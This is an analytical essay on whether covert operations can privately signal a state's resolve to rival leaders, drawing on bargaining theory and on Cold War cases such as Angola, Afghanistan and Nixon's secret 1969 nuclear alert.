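# Covert action as a private signal of resolve to rival leaders

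## What covert action hides, and from whom

In covert action, a state tries to change political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding or denying its role. Its forms include coups, sabotage, propaganda under a false name and weapons for another country's rebels. The practice is ancient, but Warner (2019) observes in *A Matter of Trust* that scholars have defined and studied it as such for only a few decades. Most have treated secrecy as a way to keep people ignorant. Over the last decade or so, a smaller group of international relations scholars has asked whether a covert operation can also inform someone. A rival state's leaders often find out, or guess, who is behind an operation, and they may then learn from it how far the sponsor is prepared to go.

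### Covert, clandestine and merely unacknowledged

Discussions of covert action usually start with American law. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine 2022), written for the US Congress, explains that the statute covers activities meant to influence conditions abroad where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The effects are visible, and only the sponsor is hidden. When the CIA orchestrated the overthrow of Iran's government in 1953, everyone in Tehran could see that the government had fallen, but Washington concealed its own role.

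A clandestine operation hides more than a covert one, because the sponsor wants nobody to notice that anything has happened. Pasquale and Johnson (2019), in *Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument*, distinguish covert operations, which conceal the actor, from clandestine ones, which conceal the action. Recruiting a spy inside a foreign ministry is the standard example of a clandestine operation. If the recruitment goes well, the ministry carries on as before. A clandestine operation that goes unnoticed, as intended, therefore can't signal anything to a rival.

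At the other end, a state uses force more or less openly but does not admit responsibility. Russian troops fought in eastern Ukraine in 2014 without Moscow's acknowledgement, but de Buchet (2025) recalls in *Crisis of Secrecy* that photographs from personal smartphones, shared on social media, proved they were there. *Denying the Obvious*, a study of how people in a target country react to such attacks, calls these actions "covert in name only". Anyone who cares to know the sponsor's identity knows it without an admission.

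Operations move between these categories. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, has said he commanded the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a covert operation, yet the US government acknowledged it afterwards. Pasquale and Johnson say it is unclear whether the government had planned to. A helicopter crashed in the compound and left obvious traces of American involvement, and without the crash the team might have got away unidentified. William Colby, a former CIA director whom DeVine cites, thought planners should assume the American role in any covert action would eventually become public. According to Warner, planners need deniability for a crucial period, often just until the operation is complete, and afterwards they need it less or not at all.

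The legal label can also mislead anyone studying what a rival perceives. Congress uses it to settle who must authorise an operation and which committees must be told. In legislation for the 2019 fiscal year, for instance, Congress classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as "traditional military activity", exempting them from the covert action rules. An engineer in the target country who examines a wrecked server cannot tell which rules applied.

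### Secret from whom?

During the Korean War, the Soviet Union based regiments of MiG-15 fighters on Chinese airfields in Manchuria. American pilots first met the jets in November 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*. The political scientist Austin Carson treats the resulting air war between the two superpowers as a central case in his book *Secret Wars* (2018). Rival great powers often knew about each other's hidden activity and colluded in keeping it quiet, according to a Lawfare review of the book. Because the Soviet role in Korea was secret even though the enemy's leaders knew about it, explaining the secrecy requires considering each possible audience separately.

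Governments usually hide covert action first from the target's intelligence services. These services collect the wreckage, the intercepted radio traffic or the malicious code, so keeping a secret from them means depriving them of evidence. But *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2026) points out that a government that leaves no direct evidence still risks exposure through "strategic inferences" about who wanted the outcome and who had the means. Against a professional service, secrecy therefore mostly limits how confident the analysts can be.

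A sponsor who wants to send a message through covert action has to reach the target's leaders, who know roughly what their intelligence services tell them. A correct finding may reach them late, be so hedged that they set it aside, or never leave the agency. Unlike analysts, leaders can also know about the operation and act as if they did not.

The target's leaders may have good reason to help the sponsor keep a covert action secret from their own public. Citizens who learn that a foreign power is killing their soldiers may demand revenge. In Carson's account, which Warner summarises, silence on both sides relieved each government of "hawkish" pressure at home and left room to bargain.

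A sponsor may also hide an operation from its own public. As a review of Carson's book in Small Wars Journal (2020) notes, scholars had long recognised that a government may do this to avoid a backlash from domestic "doves" as well as to deceive its opponent. The secrecy is rarely complete, even at home. An American president, for example, must sign a written finding for each covert action and notify the intelligence committees of Congress.

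The last group is third states, including the target's allies, the sponsor's allies and any others whose vote or goodwill either side may want later. Some have intelligence services good enough to work out the truth. The sponsor mostly wants these states to be able to keep treating it as law-abiding. Warner suggests this as a further motive for secrecy, since a state builds coalitions more easily when others see it following international norms and see its opponents breaking them. Local partners, such as a rebel group that receives weapons, generally know who the sponsor is.

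Keeping these audiences apart has become harder, because a photograph posted online reaches all of them at once. De Buchet cites research by Michael Poznansky, who found that decision-makers are highly aware of the risk that phones and networks will expose an operation, and so authorise covert action more cautiously.

### Resolve, and why a state cannot simply announce it

A rival's leaders might learn from a covert operation about the sponsor's resolve, meaning its willingness to accept losses and risks to protect an interest. In *Covert Communication*, the article that shaped the present debate, Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) define resolve similarly, as "determination to stand firm to protect one's interest". In a review of the article, *Article Review 76*, O'Rourke (2017) points out that resolve may concern a single dispute or may be a general disposition that a rival should expect to meet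 everywhere.

Resolve is hard to observe because it depends on how much a government cares about something and how much pain it will accept, and outsiders see neither directly. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) uses a simple bargaining model to show why asking a government about its resolve fails. State A decides how much of some disputed good to seize, on a scale from 0 to 1. State B then either accepts the loss or fights. If *p* is the chance that A would win a war, and *c* is the cost of war to B relative to how much B values what is at stake, then B will tolerate any seizure up to *p* + *c*. A resolute B has a low *c*, so it gives up less before it fights.

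Suppose *p* is 0.5, and A does not know whether B is resolute (*c* = 0.1) or irresolute (*c* = 0.3). A resolute B fights over anything above 0.6, while an irresolute B accepts up to 0.8. Suppose also that B announces, before A moves, that it will fight over anything above 0.6. If A believed this, it would stop at 0.6. But an irresolute B would then make the same announcement, to keep an extra 0.2. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement.

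Fearon's historical case is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect. Three days earlier Germany's secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders had discounted the threat in advance because Russia would have blustered even if it meant to give way. States sometimes hide their resolve too. Germany's chancellor concealed how firmly he backed Austria because candour would have made Germany look like the aggressor.

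The result has limits. Fearon allows that talk can be credible when two states deal with each other often enough that a reputation for honesty is worth keeping. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) discusses models in which costless talk conveys information when several issues are at stake, but could not if there were only one. Still, in a single dispute where each side wants the other to back off, private assurances are weak evidence, and most theorists look for something stronger.

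### Two ways to make a signal expensive

The standard answer is that a state can show resolve by doing something that an irresolute state would lose too much by copying. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this, and nearly all later work starts from that distinction.

A state sinks costs when it spends resources now that it cannot recover, whatever happens next. Burning a pile of money in front of a rival would be the pure case, because it does nothing to improve the state's position in a war and serves only as evidence that the state cares enough to spend the money. A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down, usually by making a public commitment. A president who promises on television to defend an ally, and then does not, faces angry voters and doubtful allies. If no challenge comes, the promise does the state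 no harm. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does next. Real signals mix these types. Mobilising an army costs money at once, but it also prepares the state to fight, which makes fighting more attractive compared with retreat. Slantchev argues that military actions generally have both effects.

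A sunk cost can inform a rival even if nobody else sees it. Hand-tying through a public promise requires an audience that has heard the promise and will punish the leader for breaking it.

### Knowing, and knowing that the other knows

A public threat also creates what game theorists call common knowledge, which a covert operation usually does not. When a president makes a threat on television, the rival hears it, the president knows that the rival heard it, the rival knows that the president knows, and so on without end. Two leaders can both know a fact without it being common knowledge between them.

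Suppose there is an explosion at a weapons plant, and the target's leaders correctly conclude that a particular neighbour caused it. Both sides now know who did it, but the neighbour may be unsure whether the target has traced the explosion or put it down to an accident. The target may be unsure whether the neighbour expected to be found out. If the neighbour meant the explosion as a warning, it cannot tell whether the target received the warning, and the target can ignore it without appearing to.

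These gaps let the two sides keep interpreting the same event differently. Fearon mentions Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that truly rational people cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that their rationality and their differing estimates of some event cannot both be common knowledge between them. The theorem does not require their interpretations to converge if each side keeps its own private.

Private signals usually fall somewhere in between, with each side fairly sure of the facts and less sure of what the other side believes about them. This uncertainty comes from deniability towards the rival, not from secrecy towards the public. Two leaders who speak alone can make something common knowledge between themselves, and a sponsor who privately admits an operation through a back channel does much the same. The uncertainty can also shrink over time. In Korea, each government could watch the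 other decline, month after month, to announce something it plainly knew, and that silence was evidence of what the other side understood.

### The conventional view

Covert action therefore looks like a poor way to show resolve. Carson and Yarhi-Milo dispute this conclusion, but they report that most existing research treats covert action as "uniquely uninformative" and as something states often do instead of signalling. O'Rourke likewise describes the conventional wisdom as being that states intervene covertly to conceal their role and to give away as little information as they can. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in *International Security*, describes a parallel trade-off for secret weapons, which a state can show off for political advantage or hide so that they still work in a war.

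Sceptics doubt that covert action can signal resolve because a leader who acts in secret makes no public promise. Nobody at home can punish a retreat, so the action does not tie the leader's hands. Deniability also lets the state back out, an option a resolute state is supposed to give up. The rival may not be sure who acted, or whether the action was meant as a message. Carson himself observed in an interview with E-International Relations that when rivals help to keep each other's secrets, involvement becomes less risky, and a state confident that nobody will expose it may be more willing to intervene. Lower risk also makes the action easier for an irresolute state to copy, which supports the sceptics' case.

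This argument rests mostly on the public not knowing about the action, so it is a much stronger objection to hand-tying than to sunk costs. An intelligence service that counts crates of weapons crossing a border can estimate what they cost the sender, even if the public never hears of them.

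## The argument that secret operations can show resolve

Counting crates is close to the heart of the theory that Carson and Yarhi-Milo published in 2017. They begin from episodes that the conventional view explains badly, such as Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, which suggest that leaders have used covert action to convey intentions and coerce adversaries. Their claim is that a state's local allies and its strategic rivals tend to see such operations, can make sense of them as messages, and have grounds to believe the messages. The argument breaks down into four premises and a conclusion:

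1. Local allies and strategic rivals usually observe covert action, even when the public does not.
2. States share conventions for reading what they observe.
3. A state that starts or expands a covert operation pays costs and runs risks.
4. An irresolute state would avoid those costs and risks.
5. Observers may therefore infer that a state which starts or expands an operation is resolved.

### How well each step holds up

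The claim that allies and rivals usually notice covert operations (premise 1) has the best support. Carson applies the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on everyday social interaction to states. In an interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*, 2019), he borrows Goffman's idea of a backstage and describes two powers in a limited war as performers who share one. The adversary is a "co-star" and sees what happens there, while domestic audiences usually cannot. The CIA's review essay *Covert Action Reconsidered* reports his finding that both sides in Vietnam and Afghanistan, as in Korea, "knew full well" about the covert assistance. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) go further and argue that plausible deniability "barely existed even in its supposed heyday".

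A long list of operations that the rival's leaders never noticed, or blamed on someone else, would be evidence against this premise. Such a list is hard to compile because a government has no records of an operation it missed. The wars that scholars have studied most closely also involved large arms programmes, which are about the hardest kind of covert action to hide, so the premise is more likely to hold for those programmes than for a single act of sabotage.

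The idea of shared conventions (premise 2) is harder to establish. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, quoted by O'Rourke, write that states "share a basic communicative grammar" for covert activity. An observer would then have to recognise, for instance, that moving from cash to weapons is an escalation. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, offers some indirect support. It discusses RUSI researcher Matthew Redhead's argument that certain practices violate accepted "rules of the game", which implies that states had such rules. The commentary concedes that a sceptic may find talk of rules in covert action disingenuous.

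Asked about Donald Trump, Carson guessed that an increase in covert aid for Saudi operations in Yemen could mean far more things coming from Trump than from George W. Bush or Barack Obama. If so, the argument has a limit, because an observer has to know the sender as well as the conventions. The premise would be false if experienced officials regularly interpreted the same operation in incompatible ways.

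Few people dispute premise 3, that covert action uses resources and carries risk. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that the sponsor spends resources it cannot recover, risks harsher retaliation, and risks political trouble at home. O'Rourke accepts all three and objects only that open intervention involves more of each. Some of these burdens may be smaller than they look, though. *Denying the Obvious* reports three survey experiments in which Americans read that Iran or Qatar had attacked US commercial ships in the Persian Gulf. All respondents saw evidence of who was responsible, but those who read that the attacker denied it were less supportive of escalation than those who read that the attacker claimed responsibility. The respondents were members of the public reacting to a fictional attack, so the result does not show how a cabinet would react. But if denial reduces support for escalation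 in this way, the sponsor of a covert operation runs less risk of retaliation than the violence of the operation would suggest. Operations that used almost no resources and put the sponsor in no danger would be direct counterexamples to the premise.

Most of the work falls to premise 4, that an irresolute state would stay out. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that the sponsor is resolute, and that a resolute sponsor would run a given operation 80% of the time. If an irresolute sponsor would run it only 20% of the time, then seeing the operation should raise the rival's estimate from 50% to 80%. If an irresolute sponsor would run it 60% of the time, the estimate goes up only to about 57%. And if both would run it equally often, the rival learns nothing about resolve, however clearly it sees the operation and however well it knows the conventions. In general, if *q* is the rival's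 starting estimate, and *r* and *s* are the chances that a resolute and an irresolute state would act, the new estimate is

*qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*s*).

Costs and risks help the argument by lowering *s*. How much they lower it depends on what an irresolute state gains by passing for a resolute one. In Fearon's bargaining example, a successful bluff was worth an extra 0.2 of the disputed good, so an irresolute state would be willing to run any operation that cost it less than that.

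The value of *r* can also fall. O'Rourke asks why observers should not take a covert intervention as a sign of weakness, since a committed state could have acted openly. Suppose resolute states mostly act openly and choose the covert operation only 30% of the time, while irresolute states choose it 60% of the time. A rival that sees the operation should then lower its estimate that the state is resolute from 50% to 33%. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when a leader has no practical open option, observers compare covert action with diplomacy or with doing nothing.

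Premise 4 would be false if leaders repeatedly launched operations after privately deciding not to go far for the interest at stake. The conclusion would be false if rival leaders noticed operations, correctly judged how much the sponsor had spent and risked, and still thought the sponsor no more determined than before.

### Two questions for two archives

Historians have to use different governments' files to establish whether a sponsor meant an operation as a message and whether the rival took a message from it. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Carson describes a case in which the two answers differ. During the Vietnam War, the Nixon administration moved aircraft around to simulate a nuclear alert, hoping to press Moscow and North Vietnam into a peace deal. Nixon's intention is clear enough, but historians have found little evidence that Moscow thought the alert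 credible or even understood it.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo draw their main evidence from process tracing, which means following a case step by step through the record to check whether the links a theory predicts were there. They study the conflicts in Angola and Afghanistan, where Soviet and American leaders intervened covertly. They treat the interventions as a nested set of cases, so that each superpower can be studied as both a sender and an observer. Using what they call a trove of recently declassified material, they assess intentions and inferences separately. The telling evidence of a sender's intentions is officials discussing what the rival's leaders would conclude, as opposed to what the weapons would do on the battlefield. To show that observers drew the inference, the record must have officials noticing the aid and reasoning from it to the sender's determination.

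They report that both strategic adversaries and local partners observed the interventions and drew inferences about resolve. They add that covert programmes of lethal aid, meaning weapons rather than money or medicine, were a credible indicator. O'Rourke, who questions much else, finds their examples persuasive for each of the three kinds of cost and risk.

### Afghanistan

The American programme in Afghanistan fits the theory well. After Soviet troops invaded in December 1979, Jimmy Carter's administration protested in public and supplied arms in secret. According to Carson's article in Good Authority, the administration intended the secret supply to show Moscow its resolve to punish aggression. Moscow received this message in the minimal sense that it knew about the aid. Carson counts Afghanistan among the wars in which each side was well aware of what the other was doing.

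It is harder to say how much the secret part added. Soviet leaders could hear Carter's protests as well as count the weapons, and protesting publicly makes it somewhat harder for a leader to back down. If officials in Moscow concluded that the Americans were serious, both may have persuaded them. The weapons also made the war more expensive for the Soviet Union, whether or not anyone in Moscow saw them as a signal. A Soviet leader could therefore have come to doubt the war because it was going badly, without drawing any conclusions about American intentions.

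Two kinds of evidence could separate the effect of the covert signal from that of the other signals Moscow was receiving: a Soviet official arguing explicitly from the arms shipments to what Washington would do next, or a change in the Soviet estimate of American resolve when the aid grew and the public rhetoric stayed the same. Proof that Carter wanted to send a message would not show what the Soviets inferred from the aid, which is why it matters so much that the study traces their inferences separately from his intentions.

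### Angola

Angola fits the argument less well, because the superpowers plainly noticed each other's involvement but both seem to have misread the message. Harry Stevens's *Brush Fire to Inferno* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) argues that they misunderstood each other.

Three movements had fought Portuguese rule in Angola, and often one another. The People's Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA) was socialist and drew on educated city dwellers. The National Front (FNLA) was strongest in the north and the National Union (UNITA) in the south. The Soviet Union had funded the MPLA on and off since the mid-1960s. The United States had funded the FNLA and, to a lesser extent, UNITA, largely through neighbouring Zaire, until the Nixon administration cut off most of the money in 1969. China gave arms and training to all three, and by the summer of 1974 South Africa was funding the FNLA and UNITA.

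In April 1974 a coup in Lisbon started decolonisation, and in January 1975 the three movements agreed on a transitional government and an October election. The FNLA had soldiers but little chance in the election. It attacked a radio station sympathetic to the MPLA and kept attacking through the early months of the year. Stevens sees no evidence that Washington encouraged the first attack, but Washington neither condemned it publicly nor broke off contact with the FNLA. The KGB's deputy chairman had already described American support for the FNLA as a threat in an October 1974 report, and Moscow probably took the attacks for an American attempt to seize the country. The Soviet Union and other socialist states sent the MPLA large quantities of weapons, enough for it to hold out and then push the FNLA back.

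New American money that spring came to $300,000 for the FNLA and $100,000 for UNITA. South Vietnam received more than $700 million in 1975, roughly 1,750 times the two sums combined. Stevens argues that no official involved could have expected $400,000 to win an election, let alone a war, and that it was probably meant to give the illusion of support. In July, President Gerald Ford authorised Operation IA Feature, a CIA programme that started with $14 million in arms and funds and grew in August.

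According to Stevens, the main audience for the covert operation in Angola was Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire. Mobutu backed the FNLA and was wavering in his support for the United States. Saigon had just fallen, and Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, wanted allies to see that Washington would still resist Soviet influence. Angola itself mattered little to the Americans. A 1969 National Security Council report had concluded that the United States had no vital security interest anywhere in Africa.

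Soviet leaders instead took the IA Feature money as confirmation that the Americans hoped to dominate Angola, and they increased their own aid. American leaders took the Soviet weapons as a bid for global influence after the communist victory in Vietnam.

Cuba made Soviet resolve even harder to judge. When the MPLA's leader, Agostinho Neto, asked for 100 military advisers in August 1975, Fidel Castro promised 500, and later that month he pressed Leonid Brezhnev to expand aid and help carry Cuban forces to Angola. Stevens describes Castro as often dragging the Soviet Union along. Many American officials assumed that Cuba was a Soviet puppet, so they took Castro's enthusiasm as a sign of Brezhnev's. Soviet officials could have corrected them only by admitting that the Eastern Bloc was divided. When Kissinger raised Angola with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, Gromyko replied that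 "we have nothing to do with that country."

Small Wars Journal published the essay without footnotes, and Stevens hedges at important points. He writes that the Soviet Union "probably" saw an American attempt to take over, and that concern for Mobutu "allegedly" moved Kissinger. Carson and Yarhi-Milo's documents should count for more as evidence of what officials believed at the time. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Stevens describes what the theory predicts, that rivals observe covert aid and draw conclusions about resolve from it. In his account, each side saw the other's aid and raised its estimate of how much the other wanted Angola.

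The estimates were wrong. The United States saw no vital interest in Africa but ran a covert programme to look determined, and Soviet leaders believed it. This is close to a counterexample to premise 4. It also shows that a rival can believe a signal without doing what the sender wants. Soviet leaders who concluded that the Americans were serious about Angola sent more weapons instead of backing away. The theory allows for this, since an observer who infers resolve may decide to match it, but a sponsor who hopes to deter a rival has to worry about it.

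A defender of the theory could reply that the United States was resolute about its general standing after Vietnam, though not about Angola. This may well be right, but it leaves unclear what a covert operation shows a state is resolved to do.

### Resolved to do what?

O'Rourke complains that the case studies "at times feel circular". As she reads them, the main message of a covert intervention is that the state was willing to intervene covertly in that dispute, which the rival can already see. When American weapons turn up in Angola, for example, Soviet leaders learn that the United States will send weapons to Angola. They would like to know what the United States will do next, especially whether it would ever act openly. O'Rourke asks whether a covert intervention can convey that and, if so, how.

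Carson and Yarhi-Milo place resolve on a continuum of scope, from "narrowly situational" to "broadly dispositional". At the situational end, the sponsor wants to stop its rival from changing the status quo in one country. Towards the dispositional end, the sponsor wants its rival to expect similar interventions in other crises, or to believe that the sponsor means to drive it out of a whole region.

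This answers part of the objection. Even on the narrow version of the claim, a rival learns something it could not see directly, because it has to plan for future aid as well as the aid that has already arrived. A state that has expanded its programme twice is more likely to expand it again than one that has sent a single shipment. That inference is not circular, because it runs from past behaviour to future behaviour, and it can change a decision. If Moscow expects the Americans to match every shipment it sends, it gains less from sending another. The dispositional version extends beyond the dispute to countries where the sponsor has not yet acted.

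Both inferences only let the rival predict more covert aid from covert aid. To predict open action, the rival needs a reason to think that covert aid and open action have a common cause. One possible cause is how much the sponsor values what is in dispute. A state that cares a great deal should be readier to send both secret weapons and troops, so sending secret weapons is some evidence that it would send troops. But this doesn't hold if the sponsor acted covertly because it had already ruled out acting openly. O'Rourke notes that Washington chose covert operations against the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies for this reason, since it feared that open action would start a third world war. A Soviet analyst who took those operations as a prelude to invasion would have been mistaken. In Angola, too, the United States never followed its covert aid with an army.

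A rival may also misjudge how broad a signal of resolve is meant to be. Weapons delivered to a rebel group look the same whether the sponsor wants that one country or intends to oppose the rival everywhere. If Stevens is right about 1975, Washington was sending a broad message about its staying power after Vietnam, but Moscow took it as a narrow one about Angola. Distinguishing broad from narrow resolve does not explain how a rival could tell which one is meant, and O'Rourke asks how states are supposed to decipher it.

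Her objection weakens as the operation gets closer to the open act that the rival fears. In 2007 Israel covertly struck a suspected nuclear site in Syria. Carson argues in Good Authority that the strike showed Israel's willingness to raise the risk of war significantly to stop suspected proliferation. An air strike on a neighbour is a use of military force whether or not anyone admits to it, so Syrian leaders had to infer little to see what Israel might do openly. A rival would have to infer far more to conclude that a state is willing to go to war because it gave a rebel movement a few hundred thousand dollars.

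On balance, the theory holds for predictions of further covert action in the same dispute, and perhaps in similar ones. Showing that covert operations also help rivals predict open action would require evidence that rival officials saw such an operation, raised their estimate of an open response because of it, and turned out to be right more often than chance.

### Which audience the message is for

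O'Rourke also doubts that covert signalling is common, since states have many other reasons for secrecy, and Carson and Yarhi-Milo agree that not every operation is a signal. The historian Adrian Hänni, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, has tried to classify the ones that are. He takes from Carson and Yarhi-Milo the idea that a state can exploit the partial visibility of covert action instead of only trying to minimise it, and he sorts messages by audience into internal, peer and public.

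Internal signalling is aimed at the sponsor's own intelligence community or political leaders. Hänni's example is the KGB's killing of Soviet defectors during the Cold War. Hatred and the wish to protect secrets played a part, but he argues that from at least the 1960s the main aim was to frighten officers who might be thinking of defecting.

Public signalling is aimed at a wide audience. Hänni counts the poisonings of Alexander Litvinenko in 2006 and Sergei Skripal in 2018 as arguable examples. In *Killing in the Name of the State*, Trenta and Avramov (2026) describe related work by Hänni and others that treats Russian assassinations as "theatrical", meant to warn the domestic population, potential dissidents and foreign enemies at once. Such a killing works as a message only if people hear about it, so the sponsor gains from publicity even while denying responsibility.

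Peer signalling is aimed at strategic allies or rivals, and often at their intelligence services. Hänni's main example involves a non-state rival. In 1978 Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, poisoned Wadi Haddad, a leader of a Palestinian armed group, who died slowly in an East Berlin hospital. Shimshon Yitzhaki, Mossad's head of counterterrorism, said stories of such suffering reach other terrorists and "disrupt their judgement". He hoped to cause fear and mistakes, which differs from persuading an opponent that Israel would stand firm in a dispute.

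Showing resolve to a rival state's leaders is only one part of peer signalling, which also includes messages to allies and messages meant only to terrify. A message between intelligence services counts as showing resolve to those leaders only if it reaches them.

One operation can send messages to several audiences. When Mossad killed the Latvian Nazi collaborator Herberts Cukurs in Uruguay in 1965, its agents left a letter signed "Those Who Will Never Forget". Hänni reads the killing as a public message to Holocaust survivors and the world, and as a peer message to war criminals still in hiding. Those messages were compatible, but messages to an ally and to a rival, which Hänni's scheme puts under the same heading, may conflict. In 1975 Washington wanted to look committed to Mobutu and had no particular wish to alarm Moscow over Angola. But Soviet leaders could also see money and weapons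 on a scale that might impress Mobutu, and they judged for themselves what the aid meant.

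## When the target understands the message

A covert operation is intelligible if the target understands who acted, that the sponsor intended a message, and what the message is. In 1975 Soviet leaders knew that the United States was sending aid to Angola, but according to Stevens they misjudged its purpose. Carson, writing in Good Authority, thinks intelligibility matters most when a government coerces through physical action without stating its terms. He compares a covert message to a dog whistle, which the rival's leaders must hear while the public and other governments do not.

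A covert action can signal resolve to a rival leader only if the target notices it, attributes it to the right state, recognises that the state meant it as a message, and works out what the state wants. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the target understands the whole message only about 41% of the time.

### Where a message can get lost

Suppose a state secretly damages the cooling pumps at a neighbour's weapons plant because it wants the plant closed. If the pumps fail every few months anyway, the engineers may replace them without suspecting sabotage. If they do find sabotage, the government may blame an angry employee, or blame another state and draw conclusions about that state's resolve instead. Even if investigators identify the attacker, they may think it only wanted to break some pumps. And a government that recognises a warning may not know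 whether the attacker wants the plant closed, wants it moved away from the border or wants a concession in an unrelated dispute.

A target can fail to recognise a message even when the sender acts openly. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) gives an example from the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. After Israel broke a ceasefire, Leonid Brezhnev declared publicly that the Soviet Union would impose one alone if the United States did not join in. Late on 24 October, the Nixon administration put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3, a raised level of readiness, to show its resolve. By the next day, the press was reporting the alert widely.

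The Politburo therefore noticed the alert and knew who had ordered it. But Brezhnev had no intention of entering the war, and he had expected the Americans to see past his rhetoric, so the alert seemed to have no cause. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Others underestimated how serious a DEFCON 3 alert was. Katagiri and Min credit private communication with ending the standoff.

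A private message can supply much of what a covert act leaves out. If the neighbour's ambassador quietly admits to the damage and explains the reason for it, the target learns who was responsible, what they intended and what they are demanding. The neighbour's government can then no longer deny its role to the target, though it can still deny it to everyone else.

### Public acts that blur attribution

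A government that wants its rival to identify it as the sponsor usually wants other audiences to stay unsure, but what confuses those audiences may also confuse the rival. Joseph and Malis analyse one way to create doubt, which they call a cover story. The government does something in public that offers another explanation for how it got what it wanted.

In 1960, the CIA was organising Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. That December, Dwight Eisenhower publicly eliminated Cuba's sugar import quota, and the following month he broke off diplomatic relations, although the American ambassador had already gone home. Joseph and Malis suggest that this public hostility would have given people an explanation for Castro's fall that did not involve the CIA, so drawing attention to Cuba was not simply foolish, as the usual view of secrecy implies. American intelligence privately expected Soviet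 help to blunt the economic pressure, but outsiders could not be sure of that, and one exile leader predicted that economic paralysis and discontent would bring Castro down within three months.

Suppose a hostile government has a 10% chance of falling by itself, 40% under public economic pressure, 50% under a covert operation and 70% under both. Suppose also that nothing leaks and that observers initially put the chance of a covert operation at 50%, with or without public pressure. If the government falls without public pressure, they should raise that estimate to 83%. If it falls under public pressure, they should raise it only to 64%, because the pressure alone could have brought it down.

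The technique fails if observers believe that states that apply public pressure nearly always act covertly as well. Joseph and Malis also accept that public hostility can attract scrutiny while an operation is still under way. Soon after Eisenhower broke relations with Cuba, the *New York Times* began reporting speculation that the CIA was training an invasion force.

The audience in the Joseph and Malis model consists of those who would punish the sponsor for acting covertly, such as voters, legislators or foreign governments. Their reasoning also applies to a rival that has only circumstantial evidence, so a cover story would weaken the signal to that rival. But in the model, direct evidence removes all doubt, and a cover story no longer helps. A sponsor can therefore mislead the public and still reach the rival's leaders if the rival's intelligence service has intercepts or captured equipment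 that the public has not seen. If the service is weaker, the cover story may also hide the sponsor's role from the rival's leaders.

Public acts can also make a covert operation easier to interpret. Carter's protests over Afghanistan gave Moscow a good idea of what the secret arms shipments were for. A public quarrel can help the target guess the motive for an operation even when it makes it harder to establish who carried it out.

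### An alert for Soviet eyes only

The secret American nuclear alert of October 1969 is a useful test because records of both the American plans and the American assessment of the response survive. The United States moved its own forces and did not hide from Moscow whose they were, so the alert was not covert action in the strict sense. Moscow could easily tell who was responsible, which makes the other difficulties in interpreting the signal easier to see.

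Nixon came to office believing that threats could change an adversary's conduct. Burr and Kimball (2015) explain in *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"* that he drew this lesson partly from the end of the Korean War, when he was Eisenhower's vice president. In May 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told India's prime minister that the war might widen if the armistice talks failed, assuming that the Indians would tell China. Eisenhower later remembered this as a warning that he would use nuclear weapons and thought it had been decisive. A State Department official who checked the files in 1965 found no documents supporting a threat that specific. Burr and Kimball doubt that American warnings were critical to China's decision, though Carson allows that atomic diplomacy may have helped. Either way, Nixon was copying a signal without good evidence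 of how the other side had received it.

Nixon wanted Moscow to make North Vietnam negotiate. According to *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002), he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the Soviet Union supplied 85% of North Vietnam's weapons and had great influence there. In the spring and summer of 1969 the US Navy practised laying mines, hoping that Hanoi would expect a blockade of its main port, but this had no visible effect. On 27 September, Nixon telephoned Kissinger, by arrangement, during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. His message for Dobrynin was that a train had "just left the station", a warning that events could get out of control if Moscow did not help over Vietnam. The administration was preparing a plan to mine and bomb North Vietnam in early November, but in October Nixon dropped it and used the nuclear alert instead.

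The Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969), a set of memoranda and orders, shows how the test was designed. On 11 October the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, promised Nixon actions that would be "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening". The actions had to look to Moscow like increased readiness for a confrontation. They also had to require no extra money or consultation with allies, and have a plausible explanation for the public.

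Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, was to stop its training flights on 13 October and put more aircraft on ground alert. Other commands would follow two days later, so that readiness would seem to be increasing. The Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean was to cut its radio transmissions. The planners meant to continue until American intelligence showed that Moscow had noticed, and they set up a special watch for signs of this. If journalists asked, spokesmen were to say that the forces were just testing their readiness.

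Later measures went further. The Joint Chiefs ordered as many missile submarines to sea as feasible and ordered closer surveillance of Soviet ships bound for North Vietnam. Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear-armed bombers to fly an airborne alert over eastern Alaska from 26 October. Planners rejected extra reconnaissance flights around the Soviet Union because they might cause an incident. The alert ended on 30 October.

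### What Moscow seems to have noticed

During the alert, Washington was unsure whether anyone had received the message. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces the questions that Laird's staff prepared for a meeting on 20 October, including whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese were picking up the tests and, if so, what effect the tests were having. But the Soviet navy had noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and on 22 October the Joint Chiefs recommended keeping the ships there.

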